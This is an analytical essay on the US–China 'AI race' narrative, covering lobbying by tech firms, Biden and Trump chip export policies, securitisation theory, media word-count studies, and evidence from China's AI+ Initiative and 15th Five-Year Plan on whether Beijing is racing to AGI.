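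In April 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He warned that Chinese technology companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat", and said American companies would fall behind them if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. Two years earlier, when he was trying to win over the Chinese government, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square. He made a similar argument in an August 2026 essay, favouring "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

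Military suppliers used the same warning to ask for money rather than freedom from rules. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir, a software company whose chief executive made similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The warnings may have contributed to the increase, but the release of ChatGPT in the middle of that period would have made any defence ministry more interested in AI.

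Researchers warned early on about describing AI development as a race. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of race rhetoric. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They thought the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals.

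### The Biden team and the idea of a decisive lead

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. In 2021 the commission warned that the United States was unprepared. It called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI, for closer ties between the military and commercial AI companies, and for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

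Some of the people around the commission then joined the White House, including Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and one of the commission's members, Jason Matheny. All three had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Transformer, citing WIRED, reports that this circle did much of the work behind the October 2022 chip controls.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, senior officials became more concerned about AGI. The belief spread among them that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. This increased concern helps explain why the administration kept tightening its chip controls, but not why it first imposed them a month before ChatGPT's release, when officials defended them on military grounds.

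In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior team "came back to China". Biden wanted the United States to win but still supported safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes his farewell address, in which he warned that AI could create new threats without safeguards and insisted that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing it.

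Several of the organisations in this history have received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks and is backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It funded CSET, the think tank RAND and a programme that placed AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies. It also gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Transformer discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist.

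The most detailed published criticism of the race story comes from a publication that depends on funding from a foundation it criticises. The funder is therefore unlikely to have dictated the conclusions, but the article isn't neutral. Much of it summarises research that its author, Yi-Ling Lu, did with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. Their paper, *When the chips are down*, dated April 2026 and not yet published in a journal, traces how technology companies used the race to ask for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Its method can show who made the argument and what they asked for, but not what Biden's officials would have done without the lobbying.

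### Why a few months might matter

The fullest public case for a decisive lead came from two 2024 essays, *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sets out the reasoning step by step. In its account, AI systems eventually become able to do most AI research. Progress then speeds up because it no longer depends on a limited supply of human experts, and the leading country pulls further ahead. That country uses its AI to develop new weapons, such as missile defences that can block nuclear retaliation or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's forces. It can then disarm its rivals with little harm to itself, or threaten to, and permanently stop their AI programmes.

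Invented numbers make the first part easier to follow. Suppose China follows the same path as the United States, six months behind. If AI capability doubles once a year, that lead makes the American systems about 1.4 times as capable as the Chinese ones. If AI-run research makes capability double every month, the same six-month lead makes them 64 times as capable. This is why Aschenbrenner thought that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

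Both writers hoped to use a lead in AI to reach a settlement. Amodei proposed an "entente", an idea he credited to a RAND draft. Democracies would build AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. They would offer other countries a share of the benefits, backed by the threat of a superior military. Aschenbrenner wanted to offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share peaceful uses of the technology, and China would accept limits on dangerous AI.

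Several assumptions have to hold for any of this to work. The rival must be unable to steal or copy the leading system, and research must not slow down for lack of chips or electricity. Better software must turn into working weapons before the other side reacts. The leader must also stay in control of its own AI. Amadori and colleagues identify this last assumption as the main point of dispute with people who expect superintelligence to escape human control. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the paper, runs a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, so he has taken a side in that dispute.

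The idea soon reached Congress. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI.

### From DeepSeek to the AI Action Plan

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. It performed close to the best American models on many tests and was free to download. Trump took office the same day and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Wang then bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

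Americans drew different lessons from R1. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said it showed how close the race was and proved Trump right to scrap an order that had "hamstrung" American companies. Amodei responded with an essay defending export controls, which argued that companies in democracies needed better models than China's to prevail. Each man saw R1 as support for a view he already held, but the two views are compatible, since a government could cut rules at home and also restrict chip exports.

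Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris on 11 February that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He wanted American AI to be the world's standard, and warned other countries against technology from authoritarian regimes. China signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States declined to.

Democrats in Congress spoke of a race with China too. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". OpenAI's Sam Altman, who was testifying, asked for sensible regulation that would not slow companies down. When the administration invited comments on its planned AI strategy, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and connected it to every policy it wanted, including easier use of copyrighted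 material for training.

The administration published the AI Action Plan that July with the tagline "Winning the Race" on its cover, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes. The plan promised fewer regulations, faster approval of data centres and more government purchases of AI, and told agencies to discourage state-level rules. It also proposed exporting the full American "stack" of chips, models, software and standards to allied countries. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, describes the result as more state influence over the whole AI industry, mainly in the name of beating China, and finds that this brings American policy closer to the Chinese model.

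The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues in *US-China AI Race* that the idea of a race began as an occasional talking point and became an established position, backed by joint initiatives between government, the military and industry. Once a government has written a story into its strategy, officials can rely on it without arguing for it again.

### The same race, opposite chip policies

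Biden's officials cited the race as a reason to keep advanced chips from China, while Sacks and other Trump advisers cited it as a reason to sell American technology as widely as possible, including some chips to China. The two groups favored different policies because they disagreed about how the race would be won.

| | Biden's senior officials | Trump's technology advisers |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as winning | Reaching AGI first | Getting most of the world to use American technology |
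| How near AGI is | Possibly a few years away | Several doubt that it is close |
| Chips for China | Withhold the most advanced | Sell some, to keep Chinese firms dependent |
| A company with similar views | Anthropic | Nvidia |

Someone can fully accept the race story and still not know whether the United States should sell advanced chips to China, because the answer depends largely on when they expect AGI to arrive. If it is a few years away, every chip sold brings a rival closer to it. But if AGI is distant, refusing to sell gives Chinese customers a reason to pay for a Chinese chip industry that will eventually compete with the American one. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

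Each position also suits the companies that hold it. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and gains if they can't buy chips, while Nvidia gains from selling chips. Transformer describes Sacks as an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Krishnan came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, came from Scale AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

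In practice, the Trump administration has both allowed and restricted chip sales to China. Its 2025 decision to let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a less powerful chip, to China angered many national security specialists, according to Phenomenal World. But the Action Plan promised stricter enforcement of export controls, and when the administration approved sales of the H200 that December, it still held back Nvidia's newest chips.

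### Trump, Bessent and Burgum in 2026

Trump said for much of 2026 that the United States was far ahead in AI. At a White House event in March on who should pay for data centres' electricity, he said the country was leading China "by a lot". His energy secretary, Chris Wright, added that the leader in AI would become the leading military power, National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy* reports.

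*Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, a Brookings podcast from June 2026, opens with clips of members of Trump's cabinet. Bessent said China was second and "trailing substantially". Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, said the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". The host, Ryan Hass, said the administration often used this language to explain its drive to produce more energy and limit regulation.

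In a CNBC interview in early July, Trump said whoever was number one would "really win the race". He claimed credit for letting AI companies build their own power plants and said the United States would otherwise be in last place. He accepted that AI needed some guardrails but wanted "to do as little as possible", according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026).

It is hard to argue that the United States has a huge lead in AI and is also in urgent danger of losing the race, unless such a lead can disappear quickly. Trump could take credit for the lead, and cite the danger when he wanted to build faster or avoid new rules.

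On 14 September, two days after Amodei's call to slow down, Trump posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", alleged a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and warned "traitors" and "leakers", according to Anews' *Trump says US has vast regulatory power over AI firms* (2026). Earlier users of the race story had mostly said that regulation would help China by accident, but Trump was now suggesting that some supporters of regulation were disloyal.

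Two weeks later, at another White House event, Trump said that nobody could come second in AI and that a country would either win or lose, according to a report in the Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets, *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026). He set no date or conditions for winning. That makes the race hard to declare over, so a speaker can use it to justify haste for as long as he likes.

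### How Xi and Chinese officials speak of AI

Xi and his officials talk about AI competition too, but they usually present it as a matter of China's own development. In October 2018 Xi told the Party's top leaders that China must occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". At a similar session in April 2025 he stressed self-reliance, particularly in chips and basic software, and the use of AI across the economy.

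The demand for self-reliance predates the chip controls, although Americans often treat it as a response to them. The 2017 plan named the shortage of high-end chips as a weakness five years before the first controls. The controls have surely made the demand more urgent.

Development is the other constant theme. In People's Daily, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which are technologies that countries can compete over but none can win. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which makes it sound like a tool with many uses rather than a rival to the human mind. Turbov (2026), of Cambridge University's Bennett School, writes that Washington measures leadership by computing power and the performance of its best models, while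 Beijing measures it by how widely people use AI.

Chinese officials emphasise cooperation and human control when speaking to foreigners, as Xi did in Washington in September. When the White House announced a channel for discussing AI incidents, Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry said Beijing was ready for dialogue. Such statements require little of China and make it look responsible beside an American president who talks about winners and losers. The next section examines whether China's actions match this language.

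Chinese leaders may feel the rivalry even though their words are milder. R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, told the Brookings podcast that the race is more "baked into" policy in China, where he sees a political and economic imperative behind it. He thought American politicians more often cite the race to justify policies they have already chosen. Transformer takes almost the opposite view, that Americans have projected their own race onto China. Both could be partly right if China is racing to catch up in chips and industry while Americans imagine it racing to AGI.

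### Securitisation

In the 1990s the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde used the term securitisation for what happens when leaders turn an ordinary issue into a question of survival. A speaker with some authority claims that a grave danger threatens something people value, such as the nation. If the audience accepts the claim, governments can take measures that would normally be unacceptable, such as skipping debate, restricting trade or spending money without the usual checks.

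*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews academic and policy writing that compares US-China competition in AI to the Cold War, and concludes that securitisation largely drives the comparison. AI is easy to securitise because an official who wants to treat a commercial AI product as a threat can nearly always point to a military use for it.

The chip controls fit securitisation theory well. Before 2022 the United States treated sales of most advanced chips to most Chinese companies as ordinary trade, and afterwards it blocked those sales on grounds of national security. Trump's case is odder, because securitisation usually gives a government extra powers, but he cites the danger from China mainly to argue that the government should leave AI companies alone.

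It is also unclear whether Americans have accepted his claim. Edelman said in June that AI was polling badly and that many communities were trying to keep data centres out. Voters would presumably object less to nearby data centres if they believed the nation's survival depended on them.

A securitised danger can be real. Soviet missiles could have destroyed American cities, and politicians still had to persuade voters to pay for a response. Securitisation theory explains how a claim about danger gains political force, but evidence that the danger is real has to come from other sources.

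### What researchers found by counting words

In 2020, CSET's *Mainframes* examined more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for descriptions of AI as a competition. The number of articles with such descriptions grew, but their share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015, two years before China's AI plan. Most writers used the idea of a competition to explain events. The Americans who most often used it to call for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

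So the 2017 plan can't have started the talk of competition in AI, though it may have led people to talk about China as the opponent. CSET counted competition between any two parties, including companies, so an article about Google competing with Facebook would have been included.

Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, repeated the exercise for CSET with 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI. They compared four ways of presenting the subject:

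| How the article presents AI | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| A competition | 1,702 | 728 |
| A threat to jobs | 688 | 301 |
| A source of great wealth | 670 | 337 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 |

Competition was by far the most common of the four framings, but more than 95 per cent of articles on AI used none of them. In 2020 only 1.3 per cent presented AI as a competition.

The count probably includes some uses that have nothing to do with China. A computer searched for "AI" within 20 characters of words such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "battle" or "competition", so a story about competition between two start-ups could be included. Three press-release services (PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire) account for 509 of the 1,702 uses, or 30 per cent. But Trump was the person these articles mentioned most often, so many of them must have been about politics.

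Both CSET studies end before ChatGPT and the chip controls, and are now mainly useful as history. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, covers more recent speech but doesn't focus on China. He analysed 300,000 words from politicians, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and found that racing and war were among the four dominant images. Stone, who was writing to help advocates of safer AI, concluded that companies choose their metaphors deliberately and that these advocates do not.

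The most recent comparison that includes China looks at official documents. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, collected laws, orders and strategies from the European Union, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025, and measured which terms appear close to each other. They moved a window of 15 words through each text. For two terms x and y, let p(x) and p(y) be the share of windows that contain each one, and p(x,y) the share that contain both. Their score is

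ln[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x,y)

It is 0 if the terms appear together only as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they always appear together. These were the terms most closely tied to "safety":

| | Closest term | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | health (0.52) | security (0.32) | trustworthy AI (0.27) |
| United States | robustness (0.38) | reliability (0.34) | risk mitigation (0.23) |
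| China | stability (0.24) | evaluation or testing (0.23) | rights and interests (0.23) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words to mean different things. American officials treat safety as a quality of a well-engineered system, while Chinese officials connect it with social stability. Trump and Xi could therefore sign a statement on "AI safety" without agreeing on what the term means.

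The results are less clear than that summary suggests. Guo and Zhang had expected "society" to appear close to "safety" in the Chinese texts, and "harm" and "bias" to appear close to it in the American ones, but none of these words made the top five. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which alone would produce some of the contrast. The American documents include Biden's executive order, which Trump has revoked.

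They also use securitisation in a different sense from He and Heeks. In the documents they study, the danger is AI itself, not a foreign country that might get it first. "China", "race" and "competition" are not among the top terms in the American texts, probably because the sample consists largely of rules for AI systems. A sample of speeches would have very different top terms.

### Interested speakers and sincere ones

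The warnings about China may be true even though Palantir, OpenAI and Meta gained from them, but that gain gives listeners reason to check the warnings against evidence from people who don't stand to gain. The official who dismissed Altman's "Manhattan Project" claim seems to have done this.

Many speakers also plainly believe what they say. Edelman thinks the race is often a pretext in Washington but accepts that some people in both countries "absolutely see this as a race". After publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund and bought shares in energy, chip and data centre companies. Those investments are consistent with his believing his own forecast, though a critic can also call them a conflict of interest.

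Critics of the race story have interests of their own. The AI Now Institute wants tighter control of large technology companies, and its *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the story "a critical asset for US AI firms". The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) announces an anthology of essays against the idea. These writers would lose an argument they care about if China turned out to be racing for AGI.

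Some critics of the race story accept part of it. Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", but Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying it is plausible that AI could one day let the leader hold its advantage indefinitely. He objects mainly to the belief that China is already running such a race. Chinese budgets and policies can help test whether it is.

When people argue against their own interests, that is some evidence that they are sincere. For years Amodei argued for chip controls, which suited Anthropic because they hold back its Chinese competitors. The slowdown he called for in September 2026 would have hurt the company, unless Ma Jihua, the analyst whom Global Times interviewed, was right that a front-runner gains when everyone slows down. Amodei still wanted the chip controls, so he hadn't given up on staying ahead of China. But he now thought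 that AI companies were moving too fast to be safe, and Trump answered him with the story of an AI race with China, which Amodei had helped to spread.

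## How the race story compares with China's actual AI policy

When Trump dismissed the call for a slowdown, he assumed that China would keep going at full speed if American companies paused. Whether China would do so depends on what its companies and officials want from AI. They are trying to build better models, make their own chips, put AI into factories and phones, and write technical standards that other countries will adopt. They compete with Americans in all of these areas, but only a race to AGI could give the winner the decisive lead that the race story describes.

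Eric Schmidt, whose commission warned in 2021 that the United States was unprepared, now draws a similar distinction. *How the U.S. Can Lead* (Schmidt, 2025) describes "multiple overlapping contests", in which American laboratories lead the push towards AGI while China expects the greatest gains from widespread use of AI.

### Where each country is ahead

American companies have the best models, though nobody can measure their lead exactly. Kyle Chan (2026), who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, told a House committee in April that Chinese models trailed by "several months or more". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023. Epoch AI in May and the UK AI Security Institute in July again found that Chinese open models, which anyone can download, were only a short way behind. The institute tested only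 cyber tasks, so its result may not hold for other work.

Copying may explain part of this progress. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all accused Chinese laboratories of distilling their models, and Anthropic named three, including DeepSeek. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) alleges that Chinese developers closed the gap at the Communist Party's behest, often by "highly suspicious means". Chan takes the distillation charges seriously but thinks distillation explains only some of the progress, because it improves a model only up to a point and Chinese laboratories publish methods that American researchers recognise as new. TIME cites a Stanford analysis that found more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's R1 had never left China to study or work.

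A laboratory that relies on copying can stay close behind the leader, but it needs its own ideas to get ahead. If copying works well, though, Americans can't count on keeping a lead long enough for it to be decisive.

China is much further behind in chips. Its factories can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing the finest circuits, so they use older machines and print each layer in several passes. This ruins more chips and makes the rest expensive. Huawei compensates by linking many weaker chips into one system, which uses more electricity. China can supply that electricity more easily than the United States can. R. David Edelman told the Brookings podcast that China has more spare capacity on its grid and is adding more.

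Chinese companies are also replacing Nvidia in China. According to Chan, they supplied 41 per cent of the country's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had supplied 90 per cent or more before 2023.

American tech companies are spending far more on AI than Chinese ones. Alibaba, one of China's biggest investors in AI, planned to spend more than $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. As of April, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, and they have since raised that figure. China's government is also investing, including through a $138 billion venture capital fund with robots as a main target, but this would not come close to making up the difference.

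Adoption is harder to judge. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and Airbnb's customer service system relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Edelman said that some American companies run Chinese models despite feeling uncomfortable about it, because the models cost about 5 per cent as much. But downloads bring in little money, and American companies earn far more directly from their models.

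AI adoption within China is also uneven. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments hosted by Stanford University, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang counts more than 20 Chinese cities with robotaxis and six American ones. But Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, puts cloud use in China at about 28 per cent, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States. Many Chinese state companies and agencies still run their own small data centres, which makes it harder for them to use large models efficiently.

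Both governments are still setting up their institutions for AI standards. Chinese planners want a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and a joint AI platform for Belt and Road countries, and they invite other governments to write technical standards with them. The American government has introduced standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Edelman bases his warning on 5G mobile networks, where he thinks the United States lost because it was weak in standard-setting and manufacturing and didn't invest at the right time. If he is right, a country could have the best model while the rest of the world uses someone else's equipment.

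### The case that Beijing is not racing to AGI

Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve the rest of the economy and are not aiming for AGI. On the podcast he called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning its leaders think AI will transform the country but have not organised their policy around AGI.

His best evidence is the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council (2025) published in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Officials want the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It isn't clear whether this rate is a share of people, companies or products. But these are plainly targets for using AI, and the State Council set no comparable target for AGI.

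Ministries have since turned the initiative into plans for particular industries. Officials will choose 1,000 benchmark manufacturers under the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, which CSET translated. Another document translated by CSET sets a goal of at least five large models specialised for power grids, electricity generation and similar work.

General AI does appear in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026 to cover the years to 2030. Its drafters gave the subject half a sentence, and they used much stronger language elsewhere. These phrases come from an unofficial translation by Euclera:

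| Subject | Wording in the plan |
|---|---|
| Chips and other core technologies | "adopt unconventional measures to drive decisive breakthroughs" |
| AI in industry | "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications" |
| Very large computing clusters | "feasibility studies will be conducted" |
| General AI | "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" |

The drafters named six priorities for "unconventional measures", including chips, machine tools and biomanufacturing, but not AI. Since they were willing to order a national mobilisation in those fields, they evidently chose not to order one for general AI.

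In *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Concordia AI, which follows AI safety in China, calls the wording "deliberately cautious" because it implies neither a near date nor confidence in one method. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* suggests two reasons for the caution. Beijing may doubt that building ever larger models is the only route to AGI, or it may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed idea. The writer Johanna Costigan adds in the DigiChina forum that the government's annual work report, published the same month, did not mention AGI.

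A government that expected AGI within a few years and had too few chips would probably take chips from ordinary companies and give them to one or two laboratories. The plan's chapter on computing power contains no such scheme. The plan does propose a national network that pools computing power, but Schaefer says it is meant to send work to underused data centres. That is a sensible way to reduce waste, but it spreads computing power among many users, whereas a race to AGI would call for concentrating it.

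Beijing's reaction to the H200 is probably the best evidence against the race story. The United States offered China a better chip than it could make in quantity, and Chinese officials limited imports to protect their own chip industry. Officials who thought AGI was two years away would have bought every H200 they could get. But Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told TIME that Beijing had reasons to appear as if it might be blocking American chips. That impression pushes Chinese companies to buy domestic chips and suggests to Washington that China can manage without Nvidia. The number of H200s that reached Chinese laboratories would therefore be better evidence than what customs officials told companies.

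The spending gap is weaker evidence about China's aims, because export controls and a shortage of capital would hold spending down even if Chinese leaders badly wanted AGI. Chan attributes China's focus on efficiency and adoption partly to these limits and partly to policy.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, sees Chinese AI policy mainly as a struggle between development and control. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), he and Scott Singer argue that Beijing tightens its rules when it feels confident about technology and the economy, and loosens them when it feels weak. On this account, China's leaders have worried more about growth and the Party's authority than about reaching AGI first.

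### The case that it is

Several leading Chinese companies say openly that they want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has stated this aim, and Zhipu, another large developer, describes AGI as its mission. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that superintelligence was the eventual goal. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan treats Liang and Wu as exceptions among Chinese developers, but they are important ones because DeepSeek made the model that alarmed Washington and Alibaba is one of the biggest spenders.

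If one of these companies built AGI, the Communist Party could take control of it, even if government plans had focused on factories and the state had never raced to build AGI. The state could also use incentives to push the companies toward AGI. Charles Sun, a researcher at Yale, writes in the DigiChina forum that Beijing steers AI companies mostly through incentives. Some data centres that use Chinese chips have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half, and the finance ministry has proposed a 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing.

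William Hannas, a CSET analyst who used to work for the CIA, thinks Americans who look only at chatbots will miss much of China's work on AGI. In 2022 he and his colleagues surveyed Chinese scientific papers and found substantial research related to general AI, including brain-inspired work. A 2025 study of Wuhan by Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou described the spread of AI through the city's industry and public services as an alternative route to AGI. They reasoned that systems that act in the real world can learn from what happens there.

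Hannas and Chan therefore draw opposite conclusions from some of the same facts. Chan takes the robots and smart factories as a sign that China cares more about adoption than AGI, while Hannas thinks they may be how China gets to AGI. Even perfect data on adoption wouldn't show which of them is right. It would help more to know whether Chinese researchers feed what the factory systems learn into a single, more general model, and whether the government pays them to do it.

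The five-year plan partly supports Hannas. Its section on brain science includes a promise to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system", and "build" is a firmer word than "explore". But the phrase comes at the end of a long sentence about brain research and the treatment of brain disease, and it has no date or budget.

Any mention of general AI in a Chinese five-year plan may be important. The LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* took one such mention as a commitment. A commenter objected that the Chinese phrase had been in AI plans since 2017 and is better translated as "general-purpose" AI. Someone replied that the 2017 document was not a five-year plan, and that goals in five-year plans usually affect officials' promotion.

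Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, argues in the DigiChina forum that the Chinese plan resembles the American AI Action Plan more than people think. Both present AI as crucial to strategic competition and aim to speed up its development. He quotes military metaphors from the Chinese text, such as "storm heavily fortified positions", and counts 52 mentions of AI, against six in the previous plan. Concordia AI counts only 30, evidently by a different method, but AI has clearly become a higher priority. According to Janes, a defence publisher, the plan also prioritises what the Chinese military calls "intelligentised" warfare.

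In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for the German think tank MERICS, Rebecca Arcesati argues that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. This challenges Chan's comparison of China's approach to AI with its earlier approach to computers and the internet. China could still be making an exceptional bet on AI without believing in AGI, and Arcesati's full title also includes the phrase "a lot of hype".

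### What official documents can show

Five-year plans are good evidence of what Chinese leaders want their officials to do, because they guide budgets and regulation for years. Leaders who wanted the whole country to work towards AGI would also have to tell the people doing the work. With chips, for example, China's leaders have repeatedly announced their general aim since 2014, even though Chan calls the effort "Manhattan Project-like".

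China's public plans are poor evidence of what its leaders would rather hide. The United States did not announce the original Manhattan Project, and China would likewise leave a secret AGI programme out of a public plan. The drafters also know that foreigners read these documents, so they may choose mild words to reassure Washington or confident ones to impress it. But a secret programme that followed the American approach would need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. Satellite images and information from suppliers would probably reveal some of that, even if they couldn't show what the computers were doing.

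The drafters finished the plan in March 2026, six months before Amodei called for a slowdown, so it can't show what Chinese leaders thought of his warning. A plan to use AI everywhere would also be useful to a government that had never thought about AGI, so the plan doesn't show whether China is racing to build it.

### Could the story make itself true?

Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and that the United States should avoid provoking such a race. A security dilemma could start one. If American leaders keep saying that the first country to build AGI will dominate the world, Chinese leaders may conclude that they must not come second, even if they doubt that AGI is close. Billions of dollars of American investment might also persuade them that AGI is worth having.

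China's chip policy is the closest thing to a test so far. Chan says two rounds of American restrictions, first on Huawei and then on AI chips in 2022 and 2023, turned China's long-standing ambition for an independent chip industry into an urgent national effort. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the Asia Society, notes that China wrote its previous five-year plan before the main chip controls, and he finds the new plan more concerned with security and much more explicit about breaking bottlenecks. The restrictions have therefore probably sped up the rise of the independent Chinese industry that the Americans feared.

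But China was reacting to the loss of chips, and would probably have reacted much the same way if no American had ever mentioned a race. The race story is to blame for China's reaction only to the extent that it led to the chip controls.

China's policy shows much less sign of a reaction to the United States on AGI itself. The White House published its plan for "global dominance" in July 2025. The State Council published the AI+ Initiative a month later, but had presumably drafted most of it before the American plan appeared. Chinese planners had had time to respond by March 2026, but Concordia AI finds that many passages in the five-year plan repeat the AI+ text almost word for word. The clause most likely to be a response to the United States is a mild one about exploring general AI.

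Planners also paid more attention to safety than before. They called for managing risks throughout an AI system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The 2026 work report was the first to mention improving AI governance. This is some evidence against a race, because a government determined to reach AGI first would be tempted to remove obstacles. But it doesn't show that Chinese leaders fear losing control of AGI, since the only risks named in the five-year plan are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches.

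If Singer and Sheehan are right that Beijing loosens its rules when it feels weak, American pressure could make Chinese AI less safe even without a race to AGI. Beijing might drop some safety requirements to help its companies keep up.

People who believe that China is already racing reject this argument, because the United States can't provoke China into doing what it already does. They think American restraint would only give China an advantage. The H200 episode gives them a little support, because China did not slow its push to make its own chips when the United States offered to sell it some. But Chinese officials had good reason to doubt that the offer would last, since the next president could reverse it, and that made it hard to give up self-reliance.

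### What would settle the dispute

The movement of chips would be the clearest test of Chan's view. That view would become hard to defend if Beijing took advanced chips from many companies and gave them to one laboratory, or if it dropped its limits on importing American chips and bought whatever Washington would sell. The studies of very large computing clusters are also worth following. A cluster rented to thousands of manufacturers would fit the AI+ Initiative, while one reserved for training a single general model would not.

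Official priorities could also change visibly. If AGI moved from a clause in the five-year plan to the annual work report, with money and a deadline, officials across China would notice, and foreigners should too. Hannas's view would be much stronger with evidence that the "brain-inspired general intelligence system" had a large budget and was producing results.

A company that expected to win a decisive lead would be foolish to give away its best models, so the current openness of Chinese laboratories is evidence against a race to AGI. If they stopped releasing models, the reason would be harder to interpret. Alibaba, for example, might close its best models just to make more money, and Chorzempa notes that nothing in the plan prevents this. A government order for several laboratories to stop publishing would be much stronger evidence of a race.

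The claim that China is racing to AGI would weaken if Chinese officials kept measuring success by factories and devices while American systems pulled far ahead. It would be very hard to defend if Beijing were also still limiting chip imports and spreading its computing power among many users by then.

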